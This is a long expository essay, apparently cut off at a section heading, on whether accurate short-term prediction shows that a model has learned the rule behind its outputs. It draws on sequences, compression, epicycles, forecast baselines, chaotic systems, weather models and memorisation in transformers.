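# Short-Term Prediction as Evidence That a Model Has Learned the Rule Behind Its Outputs

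## What it means to predict outputs and what it means to learn the rule

Short-term prediction means forecasting the next output of a process, or the next few, from earlier outputs. Developers train large language models to do this, and researchers score many other learned systems on it. People often treat a high score as evidence that the system has learned how the process works. That evidence is weaker when many different rules would have earned the same score.

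The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continues with 32 if each term doubles the one before. It continues with 31 if the terms count something geometrical. Place n points on a circle, join every pair with a straight chord, and count the regions inside. As long as no three chords cross at one point, the count is

$$1 + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{4}$$

because the uncut disc is one region, each chord adds one, and each crossing adds one more. There are C(n,2) pairs of points and so C(n,2) chords, and every set of four points fixes exactly one crossing. If the points sit at equal distances around the circle, six of them give only 30 regions, since three chords then meet at the centre.

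| Number of points, n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Regions, no triple crossings | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 57 | 99 |
| Regions, evenly spaced points | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 57 | 88 |

Doubling and the circle formula agree up to n = 5 because the formula equals the sum of the first five entries in a row of Pascal's triangle, and the whole row sums to a power of two. Up to n = 5, the row has at most five entries, so the formula includes them all. At n = 6, the row gains a sixth entry, a 1, which the formula leaves out. A predictor that gets the first five terms right may therefore have learned either rule, and studying those terms more closely can't show which.

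### The vocabulary

The *source* is the process whose outputs someone wants to forecast, such as a planet, a game, a program or another model. Its *state* is the information about the past that determines how it can continue, and its *generating rule* is the procedure that produces the next output from that state. The last term is enough state for the doubling sequence, and the number of points is enough for the circle count. The *predictor* is whatever makes the forecast, whether a learned system, a person or a second model. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the predictor forecasts before anyone compares the forecast with the actual output.

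There are two ways to run a predictor over many steps. Suppose the predictor doubles the last term while the source counts regions. In *one-step prediction*, it receives the true past at every step, so it forecasts 62 after the true term 31 (the true next term is 57) and 114 after the true term 57 (the true next term is 99). In *free-running prediction*, it receives its own earlier forecasts instead, so each error affects the forecasts after it. From 16, it produces 32, 64, 128, while the true terms are 31, 57, 99.

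Most of the learned predictors at issue are *neural networks*, functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters that a training procedure nudges until the outputs fit the data. Large language models get most of their initial training from *next-token prediction*, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token,

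$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that breaks off after "The Earth revolves around the", where an effective model puts a high probability on "sun" and much lower ones on unrelated words. This is one-step prediction, since the true text always fills the context. A chatbot composing an answer is free-running, because each word it produces becomes part of the past for the next.

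### Three claims that "it has learned the rule" can make

The weakest claim is that the predictor matched the source on the tested inputs. A much stronger claim is *extensional match*, which means that the predictor agrees with the rule on every possible input, whatever procedure it uses. The strongest claim is that the predictor uses the same procedure as the source. Extensional match does not establish this, because one program could draw the chords and count the pieces while another evaluates the formula, and the two would still agree for every n.

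A prediction score is an average over tested inputs, so it directly measures only how well the predictor's outputs match the rule's on those inputs. Concluding that they match on every input (extensional match) requires an assumption about the untested ones. How much finite testing can establish is partly a question for mathematical proof. A claim about the procedure the predictor uses needs a different kind of evidence, usually from examining its internals.

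The score still provides some evidence, because five correct terms eliminate many rules. The triangular numbers 1, 3, 6, for example, fail at the second term. But the five terms cannot shift the odds between doubling and the circle count, since both rules gave every observed term the same probability. In a learned system, the choice between them comes from *inductive bias*, the kind of function a learner tends to settle on when several fit the data. Someone who answers 32 is relying on a bias toward simple arithmetic.

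A predictor can also score well without having a fully correct rule. *Memorisation* is prediction by recalling stored cases instead of computing the answer. A stored table of the five terms gives all of them correctly but has no entry for the sixth. A *heuristic* is a partial rule that gives right answers on some inputs and fails on others. If the source counts regions, doubling is a heuristic that gives the first five terms correctly and gets every later term wrong.

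How much the distinction matters depends on what the forecast is for. Accurate predictions on familiar cases are enough for someone who will only meet familiar cases. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that people care about understanding because they usually need more than this. Two agents with the same track record can differ in inner organisation in ways that matter when a new case comes up. A student with perfect marks, for example, may have memorised the answers, which is why examiners try to set questions that cannot be answered by rote.

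The procedure matters most to someone who intends to change the source. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, uses the Parkinson's drug L-DOPA as an example. The drug relieves symptoms by raising dopamine and can also cause headaches, so an algorithm might use headaches to predict whether the symptoms will improve. If the patient takes a painkiller, the headache goes away but the symptom relief remains, and the prediction fails. The essay describes a view that causal relations are the predictive relations that survive such interventions. It cautions that even a relation that survives does not by itself reveal the mechanism, which someone can find only by measuring and manipulating the parts.

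### Two settings

In one setting, a model predicts an outside process, such as the sky, a board game, a patient, or the text of the internet. Much current interest is in *world models*, which predict how an environment changes, often in response to an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that next-token prediction over sufficiently diverse data may implicitly teach a network a mixture of such models. It also warns that producing plausible sequences does not imply that a model can accurately predict what an action will do. As in the 31-or-32 problem, the model may fit the cases it has seen and still be wrong about a new one.

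In the other setting, the source is a model, and an observer tries to forecast its outputs. *Simulatability* is the usual term for how well an observer can do this, typically with the help of an explanation. For example, a lender's model might decide on income alone, while an auditor forecasts its decisions from applicants' postcodes. If rich and poor applicants live in different areas, the auditor will be right nearly every time despite using the wrong rule. The auditor's forecast will be wrong when a high earner applies from a poor district.

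The auditor does have an advantage over the astronomer, who cannot rerun the solar system with a heavier Sun. The auditor can send invented applicants through the lender's model and, given access to its parameters, can alter the computation and observe the effect.

### The case for reading a good score as a learned rule

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He reasoned that text records what people did, and people act from thoughts, feelings and ideas, so training a network to predict text pushes it to represent what led people to act as they did. Queloz and Beckmann recount his example of a detective story whose last pages reveal the culprit. Predicting the culprit accurately requires some grasp of the story's particular facts, lies and motives,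 which a stock guess such as "the butler" ignores.

The underlying argument is about compression. If a predictor gave an outcome probability p, an ideal code uses about −log₂ p bits to record it. That is one bit for a probability of one half and ten bits for 1 in 1,024. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that next-token training minimises exactly this quantity, summed over the text. Training a language model is therefore a search for a short encoding of its training data, if the bits needed to describe the model itself are not counted.

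It does not come free in the full accounting, which Queloz and Beckmann set out using the minimum description length principle. A model M compresses data D when

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

where L(M) is the length in bits of the model's own description, L(D | M) the length of whatever the model fails to predict, and L(D) the length of the raw data. Written in binary, the first thousand powers of two take about half a million digits, and an instruction to keep doubling takes one line. The first five take fifteen digits, and it is hard to write any instruction shorter than that. So a rule pays for itself only when the data are long and varied enough that storing cases costs more than computing them. That is why advocates of the inference put such weight on the breadth of the training data.

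The argument becomes a theorem for one idealised predictor. The Solomonoff predictor, which Delétang and colleagues use as the theoretical limit, averages the forecasts of all programs, giving a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ. Its total loss on a sequence of any length exceeds that of any given program by at most that program's length in bits. If the generating rule fits in a hundred bits, the predictor loses at most a hundred bits more than the rule itself would over the entire sequence. However, no computer can run this predictor, and the guarantee doesn't extend to inputs the source never produces.

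*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a result closer to practice. It concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step while updating an internal memory. Optimising next-token prediction over such networks yields a model for which no algorithm of bounded description length can tell the next k tokens of a held-out document from k tokens that the model generates after the same opening. The required model size grows only polynomially in k. This supports the inference from short-term prediction to learning the rule, because it extends success at one step to long stretches of text. But the held-out documents come from the same distribution as the training documents, and the proof concerns only the model's outputs, so it doesn't establish that the model would match the rule on every input or that it uses the same procedure.

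An experiment by Delétang and colleagues also supports this. They used Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mostly on text, to compress other kinds of data. It compressed image patches to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format built for images. A small network of 3.2 million parameters, which they trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0% of its raw size but expanded the same image patches to 215.8%. Broad training seems to have taught the larger model regularities that also apply to other kinds of data, but the two models differ so much in size that broad training can't explain the whole difference.

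Those percentages leave out the size of the model. Llama 2 7B, an openly available language model from Meta, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but the figure rises to 1,408.9% when its parameters are counted. One gigabyte is a small test for a model trained on far more text, and counting the training script instead of the parameters is more favourable to large networks. Still, ordinary next-token training minimises only L(D | M). The objective itself doesn't penalise a network for using billions of parameters to store cases and partial rules, so any preference for the compact rule has to come from limited capacity or inductive bias.

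The link between compression and prediction is also weaker in one direction than the slogan implies. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) observes that language models make competitive compressors, while predictors built from ordinary compressors forecast rather poorly. It establishes the equivalence of prediction and compression for a restricted class of "monotone" schemes. A short encoding can also be superficial. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records into three laws. Queloz and Beckmann compare this with a stenographer rewriting the same records in shorthand, which would have made them much shorter without improving anyone's understanding of the planets.

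### Epicycles

Scientists test theories by their predictions, which seems to justify inferring that a model has learned the rule when it predicts outputs correctly. In the nineteenth century, astronomers used Newton's law of gravitation and small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be, and observers found Neptune within a degree of that position. This was strong evidence for Newton's law because nobody had yet discovered the planet. Another year of correct positions for Jupiter would have been much weaker evidence, because a rival theory had long been able to predict those too.

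In Ptolemy's *Almagest*, from around the year 150, each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels along a larger circle around a point near the Earth. Astronomers used this scheme for more than 1,200 years. Modern calculations for a planetary conjunction in 1504 put Mars nearly two degrees ahead of the tables then in use and Saturn a degree and a half behind, while Ptolemy's forecasts for Jupiter were quite accurate. Even forecasts made years ahead could succeed with the wrong rule, because the solar system is so stable and repetitive.

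Historians who went through medieval astronomical books found no sign that astronomers kept adding epicycles to Ptolemy's model, and the tables in use in 1504 apparently rested on his original methods. This contradicts The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, which describes Ptolemaic astronomers "stacking epicycles" for a thousand years. Accuracy also improved, with Queloz and Beckmann putting Kepler's errors at a small fraction of a degree, whereas the article says it barely changed when Newton replaced the Ptolemaic astronomers. The better theory won partly by predicting better, which supports the defenders of prediction, although it took some fifteen centuries to arrive.

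Mathematics explains why circles on circles did so well. Write a planet's position as a complex number z(t). A system of epicycles is then a sum of uniform circular motions,

$$z(t) = \sum_j a_j e^{i k_j t}$$

with one radius and one speed for each circle, and with enough terms such a sum can follow any smooth path as closely as one likes. A form flexible enough to fit every orbit gets little support from fitting the observed ones. Ptolemy's forecasts also concerned only directions in the sky. Enlarge all of a planet's circles in the same proportion and every direction from the Earth stays the same, so no number of correct forecasts could have corrected his distances. He put the Sun about nineteen times too close and Saturn about thirteen. The same essay in The Transmitter describes a modern counterpart, a neural network that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated orbits, which forecast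 positions very accurately without arriving at the law of gravity.

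## How the length of a forecast changes what it shows

Ptolemy could forecast the planets easily over short periods because they move smoothly. Jupiter's position tonight is very close to its position last night, so a forecast that starts from the latest observation can't be far wrong by tomorrow. With any source that changes smoothly, a predictor can get a one-step score close to the maximum before it has learned anything about the rule.

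### Baselines

Suppose a planet goes round a circular orbit in one year and an observer records its position once a week. A standard measure of forecast accuracy is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the data}}$$

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives an R² of 0. If the orbit has radius 1, the average position is the centre and the variance is 1. Each week the planet turns through an angle θ of about 0.120 radians, or 7 degrees. A forecast that the planet will be where it was last week misses by 2 sin(θ/2), or about 0.120, which gives a squared error of 0.0145 and an R² of about 0.986. A forecast that repeats last week's displacement in a straight line misses by 2 − 2 cos θ, or about 0.0145, so its R² is about 0.9998, although neither method uses the law of gravity.

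Measuring more often raises both scores, because the planet moves less between measurements. A negative score means the method does worse than guessing the centre.

| Interval between measurements | One day | One week | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R², same place as last time | 0.9997 | 0.986 | 0.73 | −1 |
| R², straight line | 0.9999999 | 0.9998 | 0.93 | −3 |

A score therefore means little until someone compares it with a *baseline*, the score of a method too simple to contain the rule. Meteorologists often use persistence (tomorrow will be like today) and climatology (the long-term average for the date). They express the comparison as a skill score,

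$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the predictor}}{\text{mean squared error of the baseline}}$$

A network with an R² of 0.9998 on the weekly orbit has a skill of about 0.986 against persistence but is no better than the straight-line forecast. Accuracy figures for networks trained on orbits, including the one Vafa and colleagues built, should be compared with the same two baselines.

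Both baselines fail at longer horizons. Half a year ahead, the "same place" forecast is on the opposite side of the orbit from the planet, an error of two radii. The straight-line forecast has left the orbit and misses by 3.8 radii, so it is now less accurate than "same place", although it was more accurate at one week.

A long horizon doesn't bring in gravity by itself, though. Write the planet's position in week t as a complex number z_t. On this orbit the formula

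$$z_{t+1} = (2\cos\theta)\, z_t - z_{t-1}$$

is exact, and it stays exact when it runs freely for centuries. The observer can fit its one constant, about 1.9855, to the record without any idea of why it has that value. A planet four times as far from the Sun takes eight years to go round and needs a different constant. The law of gravity gives that constant from the distance, while the formula has to wait for new measurements.

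Gilpin (2023), in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*, included naive baselines when he tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 simulated systems in which small errors grow quickly. One of the simple methods, exponential smoothing, forecasts from a weighted average of recent values. It often does well in short-horizon contests but did badly on his longer task. Simple methods of this kind tend to fit a small constant drift to the training data, and over many steps the drift carries the forecast out of the region where the system stays.

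### Compounding error

Suppose a predictor gets each step right with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent. The probability of 100 correct steps in a row is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 4 in 100,000.

How often a long forecast succeeds depends on whether the errors are independent, as well as on one-step accuracy. For example, with 99% one-step accuracy and 100-step sequences, all the errors could fall in one sequence out of every hundred, in which case 99% of the sequences are flawless. If every sequence instead contains exactly one error, none are.

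In free running there is a further problem, because an error changes the inputs to every later step. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), for a learner that copies an expert's actions, such as a program that copies a human driver. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

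$$\text{cost of learner} \le \text{cost of expert} + T^2 \varepsilon$$

One factor of T comes from the chance of making a mistake at some point, which is at most Tε. The other comes from the steps after the mistake, when the learner may be in a situation it never saw in training and incur the full loss at every remaining step. With ε at 0.01, the bound allows an extra loss of 1 over 10 steps and 100 over 100 steps, the latter meaning failure at every step.

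This is a worst case because it doesn't assume that the learner can recover from mistakes, whereas a driver who drifts a little usually steers back. The quadratic growth also depends on measuring ε only in the expert's situations, which for a forecaster means supplying the true past. If the error rate stayed at ε on the histories that the learner's own mistakes create, the expected number of errors would be Tε. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon therefore later proposed collecting the expert's corrections in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to.

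### Whether a perfect single step is enough

A perfect one-step predictor would have no compounding error, but Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) argue in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* that it would still generally lack something a long forecast needs. They discuss networks that predict the next *latent*, an internal summary of the observation, instead of the observation itself. Training usually minimises the squared error of a single step, and the forecast with the lowest expected error is the average of the possible next states. A world model, as they use the term, must give the whole distribution of next states so that it can be run on its own outputs.

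Their simplest example is a noisy series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random number of variance 1. A fitted model recovered the coefficient almost exactly, as 0.9001, and its one-step squared error was 0.998, nearly all of it noise. With the true past at every step, the error stays at 0.998 however far the evaluation runs. In free running it grows with the number of steps K as

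$$\sigma^2\, \frac{1 - a^{2K}}{1 - a^2}$$

where a is the coefficient and σ² the variance of the noise. At 16 steps the measured error was 5.10. The true coefficient gave 5.10 as well, and so did a model that trained on eight-step forecasts. The error levels off near 5.26, which is the variance of the series itself, so a long forecast from the exact rule is hardly better than guessing the average.

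Squared error can penalise a predictor for using the exact rule. To simulate this source faithfully, a predictor must add fresh noise at every step, as the source does. Its forecast and the outcome then vary independently around the same average, which doubles the expected squared error, to about 10.2 at 16 steps. A forecast that leaves out the noise scores better, even though it looks nothing like the series.

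If the rule is curved, forecasting several steps ahead by repeating the average step gives the wrong average. Wang and colleagues consider a source that squares its current value and adds noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Starting from 0, the average next value is 0, and applying the same step again forecasts 0. The true average after two steps is 1, because the second step squares the noise added in the first, and that square averages 1.

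In their third example, a point moves around a circle and the predictor receives only one coordinate, which doesn't show whether the point is moving up or down. A network given a single observation had a squared error of 0.165 at one step and 2.268 at eight. At 16 steps the error fell to 0.778 because one turn takes 15.7 steps, so the point had returned to nearly the same place. The network still hadn't recovered the missing information, and testing it only at 16 steps would have made it look better than it was. A network given the last eight observations had an error of 0.056 at 16 steps after ordinary one-step training.

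One-step training can be sufficient when the source is linear, its noise is Gaussian and its state is fully visible. Wang and colleagues show that, under these conditions, the fitted step and the size of its leftover error determine the forecast distribution at every horizon. Their experiments use small artificial processes, which makes the mathematics easy to check but gives little evidence of how often large networks meet these conditions.

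Language models are better placed than this, because they output a probability for every possible token instead of an average. Multiplying the one-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole text, so a model with exactly the right one-step probabilities also has the right distribution over texts of any length. Small errors add up in a simple way. Let P be the source's distribution over texts of T tokens and Q the model's, and let D(P‖Q) be the average extra length, in natural-log units, of a code that uses Q in place of P. Then

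$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\, D\big(P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big) \big]$$

If a model's expected loss is ε nats per token above the lowest possible, the excess adds up to Tε over T tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs between real and free-running text by at most √(Tε/2). For 100 tokens, that limit is 7 percentage points if ε is 0.0001 and 71 if ε is 0.01. Like Cao and Vempala's theorem, this bound supports the inference from single steps to long stretches. In practice, nobody can read ε off a training curve, because the loss also includes the unpredictability of the text itself, which is unknown.

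### Chaos

Noise isn't the only reason a long forecast can fail under the right rule. *Chaotic* sources contain no noise at all, yet small errors in them grow exponentially. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, define the *Lyapunov exponent* as the average growth rate of an infinitely small difference δ between two runs:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{|\delta(t)|}{|\delta(0)|}$$

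A positive λ usually means chaos, and 1/λ is then the *Lyapunov time*, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. If λ is zero, the source typically cycles, and if λ is negative, the source settles to a fixed point.

The map x → 4x(1 − x), which turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next, shows the effect with very little arithmetic. If x = sin²(πφ), then the next value is sin²(2πφ), so one step of the map just doubles φ. Any error in φ doubles too, and λ is ln 2. An error of one millionth reaches order one after about 20 steps, because 2 to the power 20 is about a million. Here are two runs of the exact rule from starting values that differ by one millionth:

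| Step | 0 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.300000 | 0.043 | 0.177 | 0.942 |
| Second run | 0.300001 | 0.043 | 0.151 | 0.033 |

Someone who has the exact rule and knows the starting value to six decimal places will therefore lose track of the source after about 20 steps. Measuring that value a thousand times more precisely adds only ten steps. If a forecast made with six decimal places fails at step 25, the failure is no evidence that the predictor lacks the rule.

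A forecast that succeeds until step 15 is weak evidence that the predictor has learned the rule, because a lookup table can do the same. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into a million cells, and the table stores, for each cell, the cell that the map sends its midpoint to. When the table is given the true value at every step, it leaves less than one part in 100 billion of the variance unexplained. When it runs on its own outputs, it starts with an error of about a millionth and fails after about as many steps as the rule does when its starting value is given to six decimals.

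Forecasting methods now reach this range on simulated data. The best methods in Gilpin's tests stayed accurate for an average of 14 ± 2 Lyapunov times, compared with about 5 before large machine learning models came into wide use. One network forecast a standard chaotic equation for about 22 Lyapunov times. Over 14 Lyapunov times, an error growing at the average rate increases by a factor of 1.2 million, so these methods behave as if they started with an error of about a millionth. The lookup table does equally well, because 20 steps of the map equal 13.9 Lyapunov times.

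The comparison with a table weakens the evidence less as the source gets more complicated. Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of atmospheric convection has three variables, and its states settle onto a set only slightly thicker than a surface. A table that divided this set just as finely would need more than a trillion cells. A network of ordinary size that forecasts the Lorenz system for 14 Lyapunov times must have learned something more compact than that table, although it could be just a flexible curve through the data.

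Gilpin's comparison also shows how much inductive bias matters. Large general-purpose networks did best when training data were plentiful, but methods with built-in assumptions about dynamical systems did better when data were scarce. One method did well partly because it builds its forecasts from products of pairs of variables. Most of the 135 systems have equations made of such products, so the method can come very close to the actual rule.

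### Long-run statistics

The lookup table does differ from the map in one way that nobody can miss after enough steps. It has only a million cells, so within a million steps it must return to one that it has already visited, and from then on it repeats itself for ever. A table with random entries would typically start repeating after about 1,250 steps. The true map never repeats from almost any starting value. (A computer that runs the exact formula also has finitely many numbers to work with and repeats eventually, but much later.)

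This suggests judging a free-running predictor by its long-run statistics, which remain predictable after individual values have stopped being so. The *attractor* is the set of states into which a source settles. An *invariant measure* is a probability distribution over states that one step of the rule leaves unchanged. A rule can have several of them, since a single state that maps to itself already carries one. For the systems at issue here, nearly every starting point leads to the same one, and it gives the share of time that the source spends in each region. For the map it has the density

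$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{\pi \sqrt{x(1-x)}}$$

The map therefore spends about 20% of its time below 0.1 and only 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. A table that repeats a thousand values may come close to these shares, but the correlation between values a thousand steps apart is exactly 1 for the table and zero for the map.

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) found in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* that neural networks can predict a system accurately over short times and still get its statistics badly wrong. They trained networks on 10,000 points from the Lorenz system to reproduce its motion over very short steps. One plain network had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points. But when it ran on its own outputs, it traced an orbit unlike almost every true one. The Wasserstein distance between the distribution of its states and the true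 distribution was 18.97, on an attractor a few dozen units across. This distance is how far, on average, probability would have to be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

The network reproduced the growth rate of small errors roughly correctly, at about 0.9. It did not reproduce the strongest contraction, the rate at which the true flow pulls stray states back toward the attractor. One-step training gives little information about this rate because all the training points lie on or near the attractor, and the loss compares only the values there, not how they change as the state moves away.

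Park and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to match the *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives that describes how a small change in each variable alters the next state. This reduced the distance to 0.68. A theoretical reason is that, for an idealised class of chaotic systems, a true orbit stays near each learned orbit for all time if the learned map is close to the true one in both its values and its derivatives. But this training requires the derivatives of the true rule, which someone with only a record of the source doesn't have.

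Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors*, did not need derivatives of that kind. They used data from Lorenz's 1996 test model for climate research and from the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes turbulent fronts and flows. They added noise to the data and trained one set of networks only on short-term error. For a second set, they added a penalty on the difference between the long-run distributions of chosen quantities in the networks' output and in the data. Each row of the table below has its own scale, so only the last two columns are comparable.

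| Experiment | Long-run error | Short-term training only | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, Lorenz 1963, plain network | Wasserstein distance | 18.97 | 0.68 |
| Same, residual network | Wasserstein distance | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| Same, Fourier network | Wasserstein distance | 10.54 | 1.31 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Lorenz 1996 | Histogram error | 0.215 | 0.057 |
| Same, Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Histogram error | 0.390 | 0.172 |

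Short-term training sometimes does better than this. The residual network, which adds a learned correction to its input at each layer, came much closer than the plain network trained with the same loss. In Jiang and colleagues' work, the noise in the last two rows had a standard deviation 0.3 times that of the signal. When they reduced this to 0.1 times on the Lorenz 1996 model, the networks with only short-term training estimated the Lyapunov exponent better than the repaired ones, with an error of 0.013 versus 0.050. Their penalty also assumes that the source has already settled onto its attractor and that its rule doesn't change with time.

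The alternative of training on somewhat longer forecasts can fail. *DySLIM* (Schiff, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested two established ways of doing this on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. One model's values grew without limit soon after it passed the number of steps it had trained on. Another settled onto a different attractor, where the patterns drifted to the right. Chaos limits this approach because the training signal from a long forecast grows exponentially with the forecast's length. *DySLIM* obtained stable behaviour by adding a penalty for departing from the invariant measure. *Learning Dissipative Dynamics in Chaotic Systems* (Li, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues, 2021) had stopped a similar blow-up by training the network to move back toward the attractor from artificial states far outside it.

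### Right statistics with the wrong rule

Matching long-run statistics is not enough to show that a model has learned the rule either. Shuffling a million successive values of the map leaves their histogram unchanged but removes any relation between one value and the next. The linear correlation between successive values does not reveal the shuffling, because for this map it is zero in the original order too. A plot of each value against the next does reveal it, because the original pairs lie on a parabola while the shuffled pairs fill the square.

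Schiff and colleagues point out an even simpler case, the persistence forecast, which leaves every state as it is. It preserves any distribution perfectly, so if it starts from many states on the attractor, their statistics stay right forever. Schiff and colleagues therefore keep the short-term loss alongside the statistical penalty. Each excludes predictors that the other lets through, since the one-step test rules out the shuffled list and the long-run test rules out the repeating table.

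Less extreme failures can also pass a test of overall statistics. Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, warn that a model may match the invariant measure while failing to reproduce how the source stretches and squeezes small regions. Their method tracks groups of neighbouring points in the recorded data and trains the model to spread each group as the source does. This considerably improved the model's derivatives without access to the true derivatives, and its long-run statistics remained competitive with those of methods that target such statistics directly.

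A model's forecasts can be consistent across horizons even if it hasn't learned the source's rule. If a source follows one fixed law, jumping ahead by two hours must give the same result as jumping ahead by one hour twice. In *Physics is the Best Teacher*, Chiang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built this requirement into networks that jump directly to any requested time, and tested them on five chaotic systems. After five Lyapunov times, the average relative error was 0.46 both with and without the requirement. It fell to 0.28 when the researchers used the governing equations to supply the correct velocities during training. They argue that consistency only forces the model to follow some law, which need not be the source's.

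The same kind of network, without being given the equations, had an error of 0.27 when it advanced in small steps and predicted the velocity at each one, though this took ten times as many evaluations. When it predicted the next position instead, the error was 0.59. Chiang and colleagues also trained models on the first half of the time span and ran them over all of it. A network that received the clock time as an input had an error of 0.64 after training on the full span and 1.2 after training on the first half. Without that input, the same network had an error just below 0.6 in both cases. None of the five systems depends on the clock time, so a predictor that uses it has learned something the rule doesn't contain.

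### Machine-learned weather models

Machine-learned weather models have outperformed the best physics-based ones on standard scores at horizons of up to ten days. The atmosphere is chaotic, and tiny disturbances grow very fast at first and then spread to larger scales, which forecasters call the butterfly effect. A model that had learned the atmosphere's dynamics at those scales should show the same growth when run twice from almost identical starting conditions.

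*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports such a test on four recent models that forecast probabilities instead of a single outcome. The models correctly spread errors from small scales to larger ones, but they poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors. Selz and Craig had earlier found the same weakness in older models, including Microsoft's Aurora.

A missing butterfly effect need not hurt a ten-day forecast, because the errors in real starting conditions are already much larger than the disturbances in these tests, so the fastest stage of error growth matters less. But it could mislead a weather service that used such a model to decide whether to buy better instruments. Tiny errors grow too slowly in the model, so it would exaggerate how many extra days of useful forecast more precise measurements could bring.

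## Prediction by lookup and copying

The million-cell table that tracked the chaotic map stored cases without a formula. Trained networks can forecast similarly, by retrieving a stored or earlier case and reusing what came after it. Whether this works on new inputs depends on where the cases come from and how much of a new input has to match an old one.

### Forms of retrieval

Memorisation in its plainest form is recall of whole training sequences. When a stored opening comes up again, the network reproduces the rest.

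So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, measured this kind of recall during training. They trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in the score table that a standard algorithm computes when it compares two short strings of DNA letters. To every correct answer they attached four random bits. Nothing in the input determines these bits, so a network can reproduce them only by memorising the example. With few training examples, accuracy on the tables and on the bits rose at about the same pace, while accuracy on new examples stayed low. With more examples, the networks got the tables right before the much shorter strings of bits, which suggests that they were using something the examples had in common. (Other networks memorise first and only later switch to computing the answer.)

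A table of short-sequence frequencies is more flexible than recall. An *n-gram* is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram table records how often each token followed each run of n − 1 tokens in the training text:

$$P(x \mid \text{run}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{run followed by } x)}{\text{count}(\text{run})}$$

If "revolves around the" occurs 200 times in the training text and "sun" follows it 120 times, a lookup table built from these counts gives "sun" a probability of 0.6. It can do this even in a sentence that nobody has written before, because only the last three words have to match. But a complete table would be very large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible runs of three, and most of them never occur in any training text.

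For some sources, an n-gram table is the generating rule. If a traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green, a predictor with a three-row table of those colour changes has the full rule for their order. In general, a complete table is enough whenever the last n − 1 tokens contain the source's whole state.

The sequence of whole numbers is a harder text to predict. In *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025) replaced each number with a word for the shape of its prime factorisation, so that all primes share one word and 6, 10, 14 and 15 share another. They trained a transformer on the first 100 billion numbers. It predicted about 40% of the next words correctly, far more than a simpler statistical model did, and did as well on numbers up to 10,000 times larger than any in training. The likelihoods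 it assigned also distinguished the real text from a scrambled one with the same token frequencies, and from runs of more than three consecutive square-free numbers (numbers not divisible by any square above 1), which are impossible because every fourth number is a multiple of 4.

The transformer had therefore learned more than how common each token is. But a four-word n-gram table would also rule out the impossible runs, because they never occur in the training text. Someone who could factorise the numbers would get every word right.

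In the remaining form of retrieval, the predictor searches its own input for an earlier match and copies what followed, without using any stored sequences. In transformers, a small circuit called an *induction head* can do this in two layers. Suppose B followed A earlier in the input and A has just appeared again. The first layer has marked each token with the token before it, so B is marked "came after A". The second layer searches for that mark, finds B and outputs it. Because the match comes from the input, copying works on names, codes and whole sources that were absent from training, so a test on unseen sources rules out recall but not copying.

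### Copying in forecasts of chaos

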